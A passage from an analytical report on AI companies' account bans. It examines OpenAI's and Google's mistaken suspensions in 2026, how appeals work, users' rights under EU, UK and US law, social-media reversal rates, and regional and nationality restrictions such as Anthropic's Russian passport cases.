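The result would be more convincing if outsiders could check the reviewers' work. Experience with social media suggests this is hard to arrange. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account suspension cases the platforms were "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needed for an independent review.

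Figures from other AI companies could show whether an overturn rate of 10.6% is unusual if they covered the same kind of ban, but this is difficult because companies close accounts for different reasons. OpenAI, for example, may deactivate an account because its owner has not completed an identity check, or suspend it temporarily because an intruder seems to have gained access. In the second case, OpenAI may be right about the intruder and still lock out an innocent owner.

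Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to publish data about moderation, are a poor guide to how often AI providers ban users by mistake. Anthropic's report covers only certain features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, and Anthropic says that the official template does not always suit a service like Claude. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 describes a mix of automated tools and trained human reviewers across its services. That description doesn't show how often Google mistakenly bans users of Gemini, its AI model.

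### OpenAI's failures of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended an undisclosed number of accounts by mistake. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) preserves the company's timestamped notices. OpenAI began investigating problems with logins and Codex at 13:26 UTC. It announced the error just under two hours later, and at 16:09 it declared the affected services fully recovered.

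That was premature, because OpenAI was still repairing subscriptions and credits that evening. At 21:19, after saying that everyone affected should have received an email, it was finding more affected users. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, 16 hours and 50 minutes after the incident began. By then it said it had restored the wrongly suspended users and emailed them about their accounts and subscriptions.

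OpenAI described the cause only as "an issue". An abuse detector may have misjudged these accounts, or a fault in billing or another system may have suspended them. The repairs to subscriptions and credits don't show which happened, because wrongly suspended paying customers would need them either way. The incident therefore shows that OpenAI can suspend legitimate users in bulk, but not how accurate any particular signal is.

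Some users said they were still locked out after the repair. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, the student Kanon0917 reported being banned at 17:53 UTC on 5 June and still having no access days later. If that time is right, the ban came after OpenAI had declared its services recovered, so either the fault was still suspending people or this was a separate decision. OpenAI's staff moved the discussion to a private support ticket, so the outcome isn't public.

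In rvarella's *Account Deactivated*, another user with a ban email dated 5 June had already lost an appeal. A member of staff acknowledged the known fault and suggested a second appeal, but the user said the system would not accept one. Staff then replied that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and the ban would stand. They pointed the user to OpenAI's privacy portal for a copy of their data, but would not explain the ban.

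In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, the user Madbaron (2026) claimed that OpenAI restored people who had waited, while those who had appealed and lost before the fix stayed banned because support could not override a final decision. In an email that Madbaron quoted, support did say that a final decision could not be reopened, and referred to appeals reviewed "before a broader fix was in place".

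OpenAI's staff replied that this ban had come a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it by hand. Madbaron had guessed that the ban happened on a Thursday, which fits the staff's version because the mass suspension was on Friday 5 June. So this case doesn't establish that appealing early left people worse off. If appealing early did leave anyone worse off, a count of appeals would include that person's ban as upheld and might leave out the mass restoration.

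OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) describes a fault that OpenAI reported on 25 June and took about ten hours to fix. Around the same time, OpenAI found that its abuse and fraud prevention systems were "incorrectly rate limiting certain accounts", which used up some customers' Codex allowance too quickly. It thought the impact was limited. This admission is clearer than the one of 5 June because OpenAI named the systems at fault. The penalty was much milder than a ban.

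On the same days, users were losing whole accounts. People who had switched plans complained, as did security researchers. A member of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, who started the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, said they had been doing the same security work for weeks or months. OpenAI's staff replied that a team was investigating the reported bans and did not yet know the cause.

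One user in the thread had paid on 7 June and lost access on 25 June. OpenAI later restored the account, but as a free one, and said in an email that it had "incorrectly deactivated" their access. Others said OpenAI rejected their appeals almost at once, in one case within ten minutes.

Someone in the thread suspected that the wrongful rate limits and the bans had the same cause. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. The quoted email, if genuine, shows that one ban was wrongful, but not that everyone in the thread was innocent.

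### Google's Antigravity suspensions

Google's suspensions in early 2026 are better explained but harder to classify. Antigravity is Google's AI coding app. Paying subscribers, some at $250 a month, had connected it to outside tools such as OpenClaw with an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use a person's login with another. They could then run their own agents on a Google subscription. Around 12 to 14 February, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), Google began cutting them off without a warning email.

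VentureBeat reported that Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind said a massive increase in "malicious usage" had degraded the service for other customers. Mohan conceded that some of the users had not known they were breaking the rules, and promised them a way to regain access. "Malicious" seems a strong word for people who were mostly trying to get more out of a subscription. Google's terms did forbid this use, at least by late February, when users were quoting them to each other, though some users thought the rule was new.

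In the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a subscriber said that OpenClaw had switched to the Antigravity login by default, without telling them. Another blamed a ban on an extension that only tracked their remaining allowance. Google staff then announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". The plan to restore access was public by 28 February, when RyanShook (2026) shared a discussion titled *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access*. Users in the first thread reported being locked out for one to two weeks. Google did not say how many people it had suspended or reinstated.

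If Google's detector was looking for outside tools, and these people were using them, most of the suspensions were correct under the rules. Google reversed them anyway but kept the rule. Counting each reversal as a false positive would therefore make the detector look much less accurate than it was, when the main failure was that Google suspended people before warning them. Anthropic's 42,000 overturned bans are ambiguous in the same way, because nobody outside the company knows how many of those users had broken a rule and been forgiven.

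Users continued to report bans after the mass reversal. Shen first wrote in *Urgent* that they might have used OpenClaw or a similar tool. After regaining access, Shen reported a second ban on 3 March and said that they did not use any third-party tools. Both statements could be true if Shen had stopped using such tools in between, in which case Google may have been acting on old evidence. A user in *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* reported another ban on 1 April while using Google's own command-line tool, which had got stuck in a loop. The user suspected that their attempts to get it working had looked like abuse. Google has not confirmed either explanation.

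### The Google account ban of November 2026

The third case is the clearest example of a false positive, because Google admitted the error and named the system responsible. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account on 28 November. He said that Antigravity required an identity check before he could use its models, and that Google banned his account while he was trying to complete it.

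Millions of people saw the post. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind publicly promised to fix the problem, and Noah had the account back within a day. On 30 November Google said that the ban was "a mistake on our part" and had nothing to do with AI usage. Its automated systems, which look for signs of hijacked accounts, had wrongly flagged this one.

Google's statement and Noah's account are compatible. A system that has no information about Antigravity could flag a sudden identity check, perhaps with new documents or a new device, as a hijacking. Google did not say what triggered the alarm, so this is only a possibility. If it is right, one check caused another to flag an honest user, and a company could cause such bans even if neither system is badly designed.

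The company also said it was greatly expanding text-message verification so that more people could lift such suspensions themselves. This should help anyone who still has the phone number on the account. Google called errors by its anti-hijacking system rare but didn't give a number. Sharma points out that most people in Noah's position have no viral post or contact at Google DeepMind, only an appeal form.

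### How one ban becomes several

When a company sells a subscription to a team, it can cut off every member at once. Tom's Hardware reported that Belo, an Argentine start-up, lost access to Claude on more than 60 accounts after a vague notice about a policy violation, and waited about 15 hours to get it back. If only one employee's account had been flagged, the other employees' loss of access was collateral harm, whether or not the flag was correct. Anthropic's half-yearly ban count can't show how often this happens because it doesn't separate organisations from individuals.

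Bans also spread between personal accounts that seem linked. AI Productivity reports that OpenAI closed a household's three ChatGPT Pro accounts at the same moment, though one was used for planning a wedding and two for reviewing code. The household lost about €660 in subscriptions. A shared payment card or home network would explain the simultaneous closures. However, this is one unconfirmed report, and the household may not have known or told everything.

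EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) covers complaints, which it calls unverified, that closures on 7 November 2026 hit shared team accounts, free API accounts and $200 subscriptions. Some of these users lost saved chats and ChatGPT memories. "Shared" could mean a normal business plan or strangers splitting one subscription against the rules, and the business users would deserve much more sympathy.

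Harm from a ban spreads furthest when many services share a login. A person who loses a Google account also loses email, photos, files and the means of resetting passwords elsewhere, whereas a banned Claude user loses only Claude. According to VentureBeat, some users wrote on social media in February that they had lost access to their Google accounts after using OpenClaw. Google DeepMind said it had cut off access only to Antigravity, and Google said again in November that users who misuse one of its AI products normally lose access only to that product.

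That assurance doesn't cover mistakes that start elsewhere in the company. In November a developer, Ed Andersen, said that paying for fried chicken with his phone had led Google to freeze his payments account. He said the freeze stopped his income from AdSense, Google's advertising service, which then got him suspended from YouTube's programme for paying video makers. He did not say he had lost his whole Google account, although many people who shared the story assumed so.

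Some developers responded to these stories by recommending a separate, disposable Google account for trying Gemini, which would protect their email. VentureBeat similarly advises companies to keep AI tools apart from their main logins. But a detector of mass-produced accounts is likely to flag a new account with no history, opened by someone who already has one.

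## Appeals and the legal right to a review

A wrongly banned user's main remedy is to ask the company to review the ban. Users in the European Union may also have a legal right to an explanation, a human reviewer or an outside opinion. But lawmakers wrote those rules mainly for social networks, marketplaces and credit checks, and it is often unclear whether the rules cover a ban from an AI model.

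### What the companies promise

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's appeals pages and their contracts for European consumers, which are Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the ban | Lists possible grounds, with no promise to name the one that applied | "May" give details and reasons |
| How to appeal | A form, after logging in to the banned account | A link in the ban email, or a public form |
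| Reviewer | The Safeguards team | "Our team" |
| Time limit | None, and slower than normal at present | None in general; a target of 10 business days in Britain |
| Second appeal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but support staff have refused some |
| Data | Export after logging in, sometimes restricted | Reasonable efforts to give advance notice so that users can export, with exceptions |
| Money | No refund after a material breach | No refund rule specific to bans |

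OpenAI commits to very little on appeals. Its *Transparency & content moderation* says only that it "may reassess" a decision after an appeal. *The UK Online Safety Act*, also from OpenAI, sets a target time for UK appeals but allows longer for complex cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that in cases of suspected violence the company may also ban the user's other accounts, and that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", even though a review is supposed to be able to change the outcome.

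On paper, OpenAI's European customers have a better standard to rely on in court than Anthropic's users do. OpenAI may close an account only if it finds, "acting reasonably and objectively", that the user has breached its terms or that another listed ground applies. Anthropic may cut off a user without notice if it believes the user has materially breached its terms.

Anthropic offers banned users more access to their data than its contract requires. The contract lets it delete everything in a terminated account, whereas a customer who switches to another provider gets 30 days to retrieve their data. Its help page nevertheless offers exports to all banned users. A member of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can also request a review with one click.

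European consumers have 14 days to cancel a new Anthropic subscription bought directly from the company for a refund, minus the value of what they have used. This could help people who say Anthropic banned them within seconds of paying, since they had used almost nothing. A contract can't normally take away this statutory right, though Anthropic might argue that it owes no refund after a material breach.

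In its general terms, which cover Gemini, Google promises users advance notice where reasonably possible, a reason, and a chance to clear the matter up. It makes exceptions where this might cause harm, break the law or compromise an investigation. The Antigravity users Google cut off in February said they got no warning.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) compared the European consumer terms of six AI services as of November 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered some form of human intervention when they suspended or terminated a user, though the paper also describes this as only a hint of human involvement. None of the six explained which violations lead to suspension and which to termination.

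### What users say happens

Some OpenAI users describe a process that falls short of even these modest promises. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, Sungat (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an API organisation on 30 March without saying which rule it had broken. Sungat answered an AI support agent's questions, but OpenAI rejected the appeal in less than 24 hours and ruled out another. The account still held prepaid credits. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a Pro subscriber says the ban notice had no appeal link and the ban also blocked the help chat.

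The mass suspension of 5 June 2026 is a useful test of appeals because OpenAI admitted suspending some innocent users. One user, rvarella, lost an appeal against a ban from that day and described the rejection as automated. They denied doing what the email accused them of, and asked how they could disprove an accusation they didn't understand.

In *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*, Zeppeli describes a ban that came a day after OpenAI closed the incident, so the incident may not have caused it. OpenAI took two days to refuse the first appeal and, according to Zeppeli, refused the second instantly. Staff later said a specialised team was reviewing the case. By then Zeppeli had moved to another provider and could not log in to download or delete their data. In *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, Vetalsmirnov reports that a first appeal failed within seconds.

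An instant refusal is good evidence that nobody read the appeal, but a person may still have reviewed the account before the ban. The system may also reject all second appeals automatically. Madbaron was sure that no human had looked at the case but had no way to check OpenAI's statement that a team had reviewed it by hand.

Human review won't help much if the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the detector. If an error marks an honest customer's record as fraudulent, even a careful reviewer who sees only that record will uphold the ban.

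This kind of review can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10,000 banned users appeal and 4,000 of them are innocent. Reviewers who judge each case independently and are right 90% of the time will lift 3,600 wrongful bans and 600 correct ones, an overturn rate of 42%. If they instead copy the original decision in 80% of cases, they will lift only 720 wrongful bans and 120 correct ones. The overturn rate falls to 8.4%, even though the same 4,000 users are innocent. Anthropic's latest overturn rate of 10.6% could therefore reflect mostly correct bans or mostly superficial reviews.

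OpenAI could use the June fault to measure how well its appeals process works. OpenAI says every user it restored in the mass repair had been wrongly suspended. If some of them had appealed before the repair, the share of those appeals it refused would show how often the process upheld a wrongful ban, at least for this kind of fault. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published that number.

Forum posts can't supply it because users who quickly regain access rarely say so. OpenAI's staff also tend to move cases to private support and close the threads, as they did with Zeppeli and Vetalsmirnov, so the outcomes rarely become public.

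The second reviewer can be an AI. In March 2026 Meta said it would give AI more power over both bans and appeals. Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). Even if that is true, an AI reviewer could still be bad at appeals if it fails on the same accounts as the detector, because a second check is useful mainly when it makes different mistakes from the first.

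New evidence helps an appeal only if someone considers it. Hackers seized the Facebook and Instagram accounts of one user, Athenia Rodney, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents but made no progress until *The New York Times* intervened.

### Why companies explain so little

Detailed explanations of bans would help abusers adapt. A group with hundreds of accounts could set each one up slightly differently, compare the ban notices, and learn which differences mattered. Attackers on Facebook adapted within hours without such explanations.

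Abusers can also flood the appeals system, since a language model can write a plausible appeal for each of 20,000 fake accounts. According to *Report Appeals*, Automattic, which owns Tumblr, classed 159 of 161 appeals as invalid. However, these appeals concerned its decisions on past reports, so they are weak evidence about appeals against bans.

OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process, for example by submitting "manifestly unfounded" notices. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for online platforms, but it applies only to people who frequently submit such complaints, and the platform must warn them first. OpenAI's broader wording may deter innocent users from appealing, because someone who doesn't know what they are accused of can't easily judge how strong their appeal will look.

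These are good reasons to keep signals and thresholds secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold the general category of the offence. An innocent researcher who reads "suspected distillation" learns what to explain and which records to send, while a distiller learns only that the company has noticed. Naming the category does reveal something to some evaders. A user in Moscow who reads "unsupported location" will know that their VPN failed to hide them, though they could probably have guessed that.

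Banking has precedents for both openness and secrecy. American lenders must give the main reasons when they refuse someone credit, and they can still fight fraud. But an American bank must not tell a customer that it has reported them to the authorities for suspicious activity. An AI company could stay silent during a criminal investigation and still tell most banned users which category of violation led to the ban.

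A human check would reveal even less, because the user would still get only a yes or a no. The main objection is cost. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026, the work would take about 66,000 hours, which would occupy roughly 74 full-time reviewers for those six months. Ten minutes is a guess, and some cases would take much longer, but the cost seems affordable for a company that bans 11.4 million accounts in six months.

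### What the Digital Services Act covers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users more rights the more a service resembles a social network. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A hosting service that suspends an account because of that information must give the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts relied on, the rule broken, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision.

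Only online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, have to offer more. Article 20 requires them to accept complaints, free of charge, for at least six months. They must have qualified staff supervise decisions on those complaints and may not rely solely on automation. Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that this body's decision isn't binding, though the platform must engage with it in good faith.

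Shared chats and public custom chatbots may be public, unlike private conversations with a chatbot. This probably explains why Anthropic says that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT as a whole, OpenAI says only that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Neither statement makes clear which rights a user has after losing the whole account, including the parts that the DSA may not cover.

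The DSA's rights to reasons and to complain apply when a company acts because information supplied by the user is illegal or breaks its terms. X's *Digital Services Act* page repeats that condition. A ban for posting malware in a shared chat fits it well. A company that bans someone over a suspicious card or network address could argue that it never judged any information the user posted. Users banned over such account-level signals may therefore have the weakest claim to an explanation under the DSA, even though they are the most likely to need one.

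ChatGPT's new legal status changes little here. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first chatbot to be designated. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts ChatGPT search at about 185.6 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include risk assessments, annual independent audits and greater transparency, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. Auditors might notice a bad appeals process, but these duties don't give a banned user a right to appeal.

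Where the Act does apply, breaking it can lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). The piece describes preliminary findings in which the Commission treats a workable appeal as a core duty.

### Automated decisions under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may be more useful, because it applies whether or not the service is a platform and whether or not the ban concerned a post. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A company may still make such decisions if, for example, a contract requires them, but it must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

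Pandit and colleagues argue that suspending a user has a legal effect because it changes a binding contract. A court might accept this argument for a freelance programmer who loses a paid account, but be less sympathetic to someone who tried the free version once.

Several rulings suggest how courts might treat an AI ban:

- In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so employees who merely approve a computer's decision may not satisfy the law.
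- In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the German credit agency SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on its score. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score from a payment processor or identity-checking firm.
- In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, whose account X had temporarily made hard to find. It treated the restriction as an automated decision, and in a parallel case found that X had not properly explained it under the DSA.
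- In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to a decision. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see. The case began with a refused phone contract worth about €10 a month.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling partly addresses the secrecy problem, because it allows someone to check the signals without revealing all of them to the user, who may be an abuser. But it is still hard to say when a decision counts as automated. The law firm Reed Smith describes a "clash of courts" in Germany over where profiling ends and automated decision-making begins in credit scoring.

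A banned user can also ask for a copy of their personal data, even if they can't log in. EU judges have ruled that a company may refuse such a request as excessive only in exceptional cases, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*. The judges have also ruled that nobody has a right to have lawfully deleted data restored, so banned users are better off asking quickly.

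Article 22 protects individuals, so a company that loses its API access can't use it. A 2019 EU regulation on fairness for business users requires a service to give reasons when it suspends a business, and normally to give 30 days' notice before it ends the service altogether. But the regulation covers intermediaries through which businesses reach consumers, such as app stores and marketplaces. A developer selling through an AI company's app directory might qualify, but a firm that only buys API access probably doesn't. The Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025.

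The contracts don't help much either. OpenAI's European terms send disputes over business use to courts in San Francisco under California law. They cap OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' payments. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid business use and exclude liability for lost business, which may matter to a freelancer working on a personal subscription.

### Britain, the United States and the cases so far

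In Britain, companies have had to acknowledge, investigate and answer data-protection complaints since 19 June 2026, according to EDPO's *In case you missed it* (2026). OpenAI also acknowledges in its terms that British users may be able to sue for breach of contract if it wrongly acts against their accounts.

American users have fewer rights. No general federal law entitles a customer to a reason or an appeal, and the constitutional right to due process restrains governments, not private companies. A 2021 Texas law requires large social media platforms to explain removals and hear appeals, but it doesn't cover chatbots. California's new rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply to areas such as housing, jobs, lending and health care, but not to AI model access. American users therefore rely mainly on their contract and general consumer law, and must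 show that the company broke one of them.

No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI company wrongly banned a user. *Anthropic sued over alleged misleading Claude Max usage caps* (Çıtak, 2026) describes a US lawsuit about limits on paying customers' use, not bans. PulseAugur's *Anthropic faces EU scrutiny over arbitrary account suspensions* is an AI-written summary of a single source, in which a user was collecting cases from other EU customers for possible legal action. Despite its title, it does not describe an official investigation.

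### How often social media companies reverse themselves

The DSA has produced far more data about appeals on social media and other large platforms than exists for AI. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives the overall figures, and *DSA appeals do they work* analyses the second half of 2025. The table includes Anthropic's overturn rate for comparison.

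| Who reviewed the decision | What was appealed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, over about two years | 165 million decisions about content and accounts | 30% |
| Very large platforms, July–December 2025 | 45.3 million decided complaints | 39.1%, including partial reversals |
| Outside bodies, January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 52% of closed cases |
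| Appeals Centre Europe, to March 2026 | Fewer than 150 account suspensions | 35% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 398,000 appeals against bans | 10.6% |

Anthropic's lower reversal rate doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes. Many of the social media complaints concern individual posts, and a reviewer can look at a photo and decide whether it breaks a nudity rule. Anthropic's bans may include many mass-produced accounts, whose owners are less likely to deserve a reversal. The platforms' reviewers may also be more willing to change a decision.

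The 35% figure for account suspensions is the closest comparison, but it comes from very few cases. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, of which over 5,000 were within its remit. It could properly review fewer than 3% of those because platforms rarely sent the relevant content. Platforms may have been more willing to send content that clearly supported the ban, in which case the true figure would be higher than 35%.

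When a platform sends the Appeals Centre nothing to review, the Centre decides in the user's favour by default. Across all types of dispute, it made 7,378 default decisions and 2,907 decisions after seeing the content. It overturned 59% of the platform decisions it could review, but counting the defaults would raise that to 88%. A default decision often does little for the user, because the platform doesn't have to follow it.

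Even a favourable decision after a full review may change nothing. Eder and colleagues report figures from User Rights, another outside body, showing that complainants ended up with what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% of the time across Meta's platforms.

Platforms also have privacy concerns. YouTube told Courthouse News that, without an agreement that protects privacy, it would not share the user data that the Appeals Centre needs. AI companies could object more strongly, since a chat history may contain medical questions or an employer's source code.

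The Appeals Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If an AI company bans someone over a payment card, a shared address or a link to another account, there may be no such post. An outside reviewer would need to see the signals that led to the ban, the information AI companies are least willing to disclose.

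## Unequal effects by region and nationality

An AI company decides which countries to serve before it weighs any other signal. People in excluded countries have no permitted way to open an account, however harmless their plans. To enforce these exclusions, the company has to work out where its customers are, who employs them and, if they are businesses, who owns them. Its guesses can also shut out emigrants, travellers and people who work for foreign firms.

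### Which countries the companies leave out

As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, which covers API access, left out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend anyone who uses its services from an unlisted country or territory, or offers access there. As of 2025, Google's list for its Gemini developer service also left out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran.

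Anthropic excludes more countries than OpenAI. According to *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the countries missing from Anthropic's list of supported countries in November included Afghanistan, Myanmar, Yemen, China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela. OpenAI serves Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. Both companies are American, so US law is unlikely to require Anthropic to refuse everyone in Afghanistan if OpenAI may serve them, though Anthropic's lawyers may interpret the sanctions on the Taliban more cautiously.

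Both companies exclude parts of Ukraine. *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа* (2026), from the pro-Kremlin outlet Life.ru, lists Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions as excluded from Anthropic's service. Russia did not control all the territory of the last four regions when it declared them annexed in 2022. If Anthropic follows regional borders rather than the front line, it also shuts out Ukrainians in the parts Ukraine holds.

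### The ownership rule

Anthropic's rule of September 2025 applies to companies controlled from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. Anthropic argued that such companies can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also argued that they might use Claude to build products that end up serving a hostile military, or distil Claude and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the US and its allies. The concern about competition is partly commercial, although Anthropic presents it as one of national interest.

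The rule closed a real gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites the *Financial Times* on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get around controls on US technology. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic still called itself the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms abroad. If that is true, the rule is Anthropic's own choice, because a legal duty would also bind its American competitors.

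In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working in other countries. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) described tighter rules for the Claude app, the API and access through cloud platforms. But Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the November version of Anthropic's regional policy page with the May version and found no difference. Anthropic presented the update as a clarification.

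As Meduza summarises the rules, Anthropic refuses:

- Anyone located in a place that is not on its list.
- Companies registered in such a place, along with their staff, wherever those staff work.
- Companies that people or organisations from unsupported regions control, whether directly or through other firms.

The September 2025 announcement did not mention employees, which may be why so many people thought the part about employees was new. It is also unclear whether an employee may keep a personal account for use outside work.

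Whether the ownership rule covers emigrants depends on its wording. Meduza refers to owners "from" unsupported regions, while EconoTimes describes a majority stake held by people or organisations "there". A Russian programmer who moved to Serbia and owns all of a three-person software firm fits the first description but not the second. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to follow the regional policy, so such a firm needs to know which reading is right.

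### Who is responsible for the barrier

A company's list is only one of the barriers that a user may face, and the company can remove only its own.

| Barrier | Example | If the company dropped its own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Anthropic refuses a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore | The firm could buy access |
| Sanctions | The US embargo on Cuba | The barrier would remain unless the law allowed an exception |
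| Export controls | The US order of June 2026 on two Claude models | The barrier would remain until the government lifted it |
| Blocking by the user's own government | China's internet filters block ChatGPT | Users would still need a VPN, but the company would no longer ban them for being in China |

The June order is the clearest case of compulsion. According to *New Anthropic Policy*, it came from the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. By contrast, Anthropic's ordinary refusal to serve China predates the order and covers every Claude model.

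The causes can be hard to separate, as in Syria's case. The US ended its main sanctions programme on Syria in mid-2025 but kept some other controls. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still left Syria off their lists of supported countries. They may have been complying with the remaining controls or may have decided that a small market wasn't worth the legal work.

The Chinese government has itself blocked foreign chatbots. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (Xie, Li and Cheng, 2025) describes a Chinese ban on Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. American companies are therefore only partly responsible for the difficulty a student in Beijing has in reaching Claude. They are responsible when they close the account of a student who has got past the government's filters.

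AI use varies widely even among countries that the companies serve. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. New Zealand scored 4.05, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so working-age New Zealanders used Claude about 15 times as much per person as working-age Indians. Anthropic serves all three countries, and scores rose strongly with income. Poverty, unsuitable payment cards and shared network addresses can keep people out of a service that is officially open to them.

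### The Russian passport cases

In October 2026, Claude users began to report that Anthropic had banned them as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. The best-known complaint came from a paying customer in New Zealand who, according to Meduza, was living there on a four-year visa and used Claude for work and personal tasks. Other users with Russian documents described similar bans in Georgia and Armenia. One user could still export his chats, but his appeal to recover his account failed.

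Anthropic's published policy names places, not citizenship. The company had not commented as of Meduza's 29 October article and, according to EconoTimes, had released no totals for identity checks or account closures by 12 November. Tech Times UK noted that nobody had authenticated the ban letter that the user in Georgia published. In that letter, Anthropic's security team said that staff had reviewed the automated findings.

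The reports fit at least four explanations:

1. Anthropic has an unpublished rule against Russian passports.
2. It treats a passport as evidence of where someone lives unless another document contradicts it. Meduza reports that the bans hit people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere, which fits this explanation fairly well.
3. It banned the users for their past. Someone who opened an account in Moscow through a VPN and then moved to Tbilisi had broken the rules, even if they complied with them by October.
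4. It already suspected these accounts for other reasons, and the passport made little difference. In June, Anthropic had said that it was sending identity checks to accounts it had flagged.

China, like Russia, is an unsupported country, but Meduza found that some holders of Chinese passports had passed the check, and EconoTimes reports that some kept using Claude afterwards. So Anthropic doesn't seem to reject every passport from an unsupported country, though it could still have a rule that applies only to Russia. Passing the check doesn't guarantee lasting access. One person reported being approved on 31 October, reviewed again on 12 November and then banned.

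The number of Russian passport holders who passed is unknown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic checked 1,000 Russian citizens living in supported countries and banned 5% of them. Within a few weeks, 50 people would have the same experience to report, and the other 950 would have little reason to post. To an outsider, this could look much like a ban on Russian passport holders.

If the first explanation is right, Anthropic hid a nationality rule from its customers. If the second is right, the bans were false positives. If the third is right, the bans were correct but punished people for breaking a rule that no longer applied to them.

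The bans of users inside Russia are easier to classify. The Moscow Times reports that Roman Maresov, who runs e-commerce at the Russian technology firm Yandex, published the letter Anthropic sent him. As an employee of a Russian company, he would be ineligible even abroad. Anthropic also had the right to refuse another user, but it did so only after he had paid $200 a month for more than a year.

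### People caught between the rules

Migrants' accounts can still carry signals from their old country after they move. As of March 2025, Anthropic's *I am outside of Claude.ai's supported locations* required subscribers to be physically in a supported location and to have a phone number from one. A Russian who has just arrived in Armenia meets the first condition but not the second. A local SIM card fixes that, but their bank card, passport and laptop settings may still point to Russia.

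Anthropic has also looked at the time zone on users' computers, according to The Free Press Journal. This is an easy way to find people in China who are using a VPN to hide their location. It would also pick out a Chinese student in London who keeps her laptop on Beijing time to know when to call her parents. If the system checks only the clock time, not the time zone's name, it can't distinguish China from Singapore, the Philippines or Western Australia.

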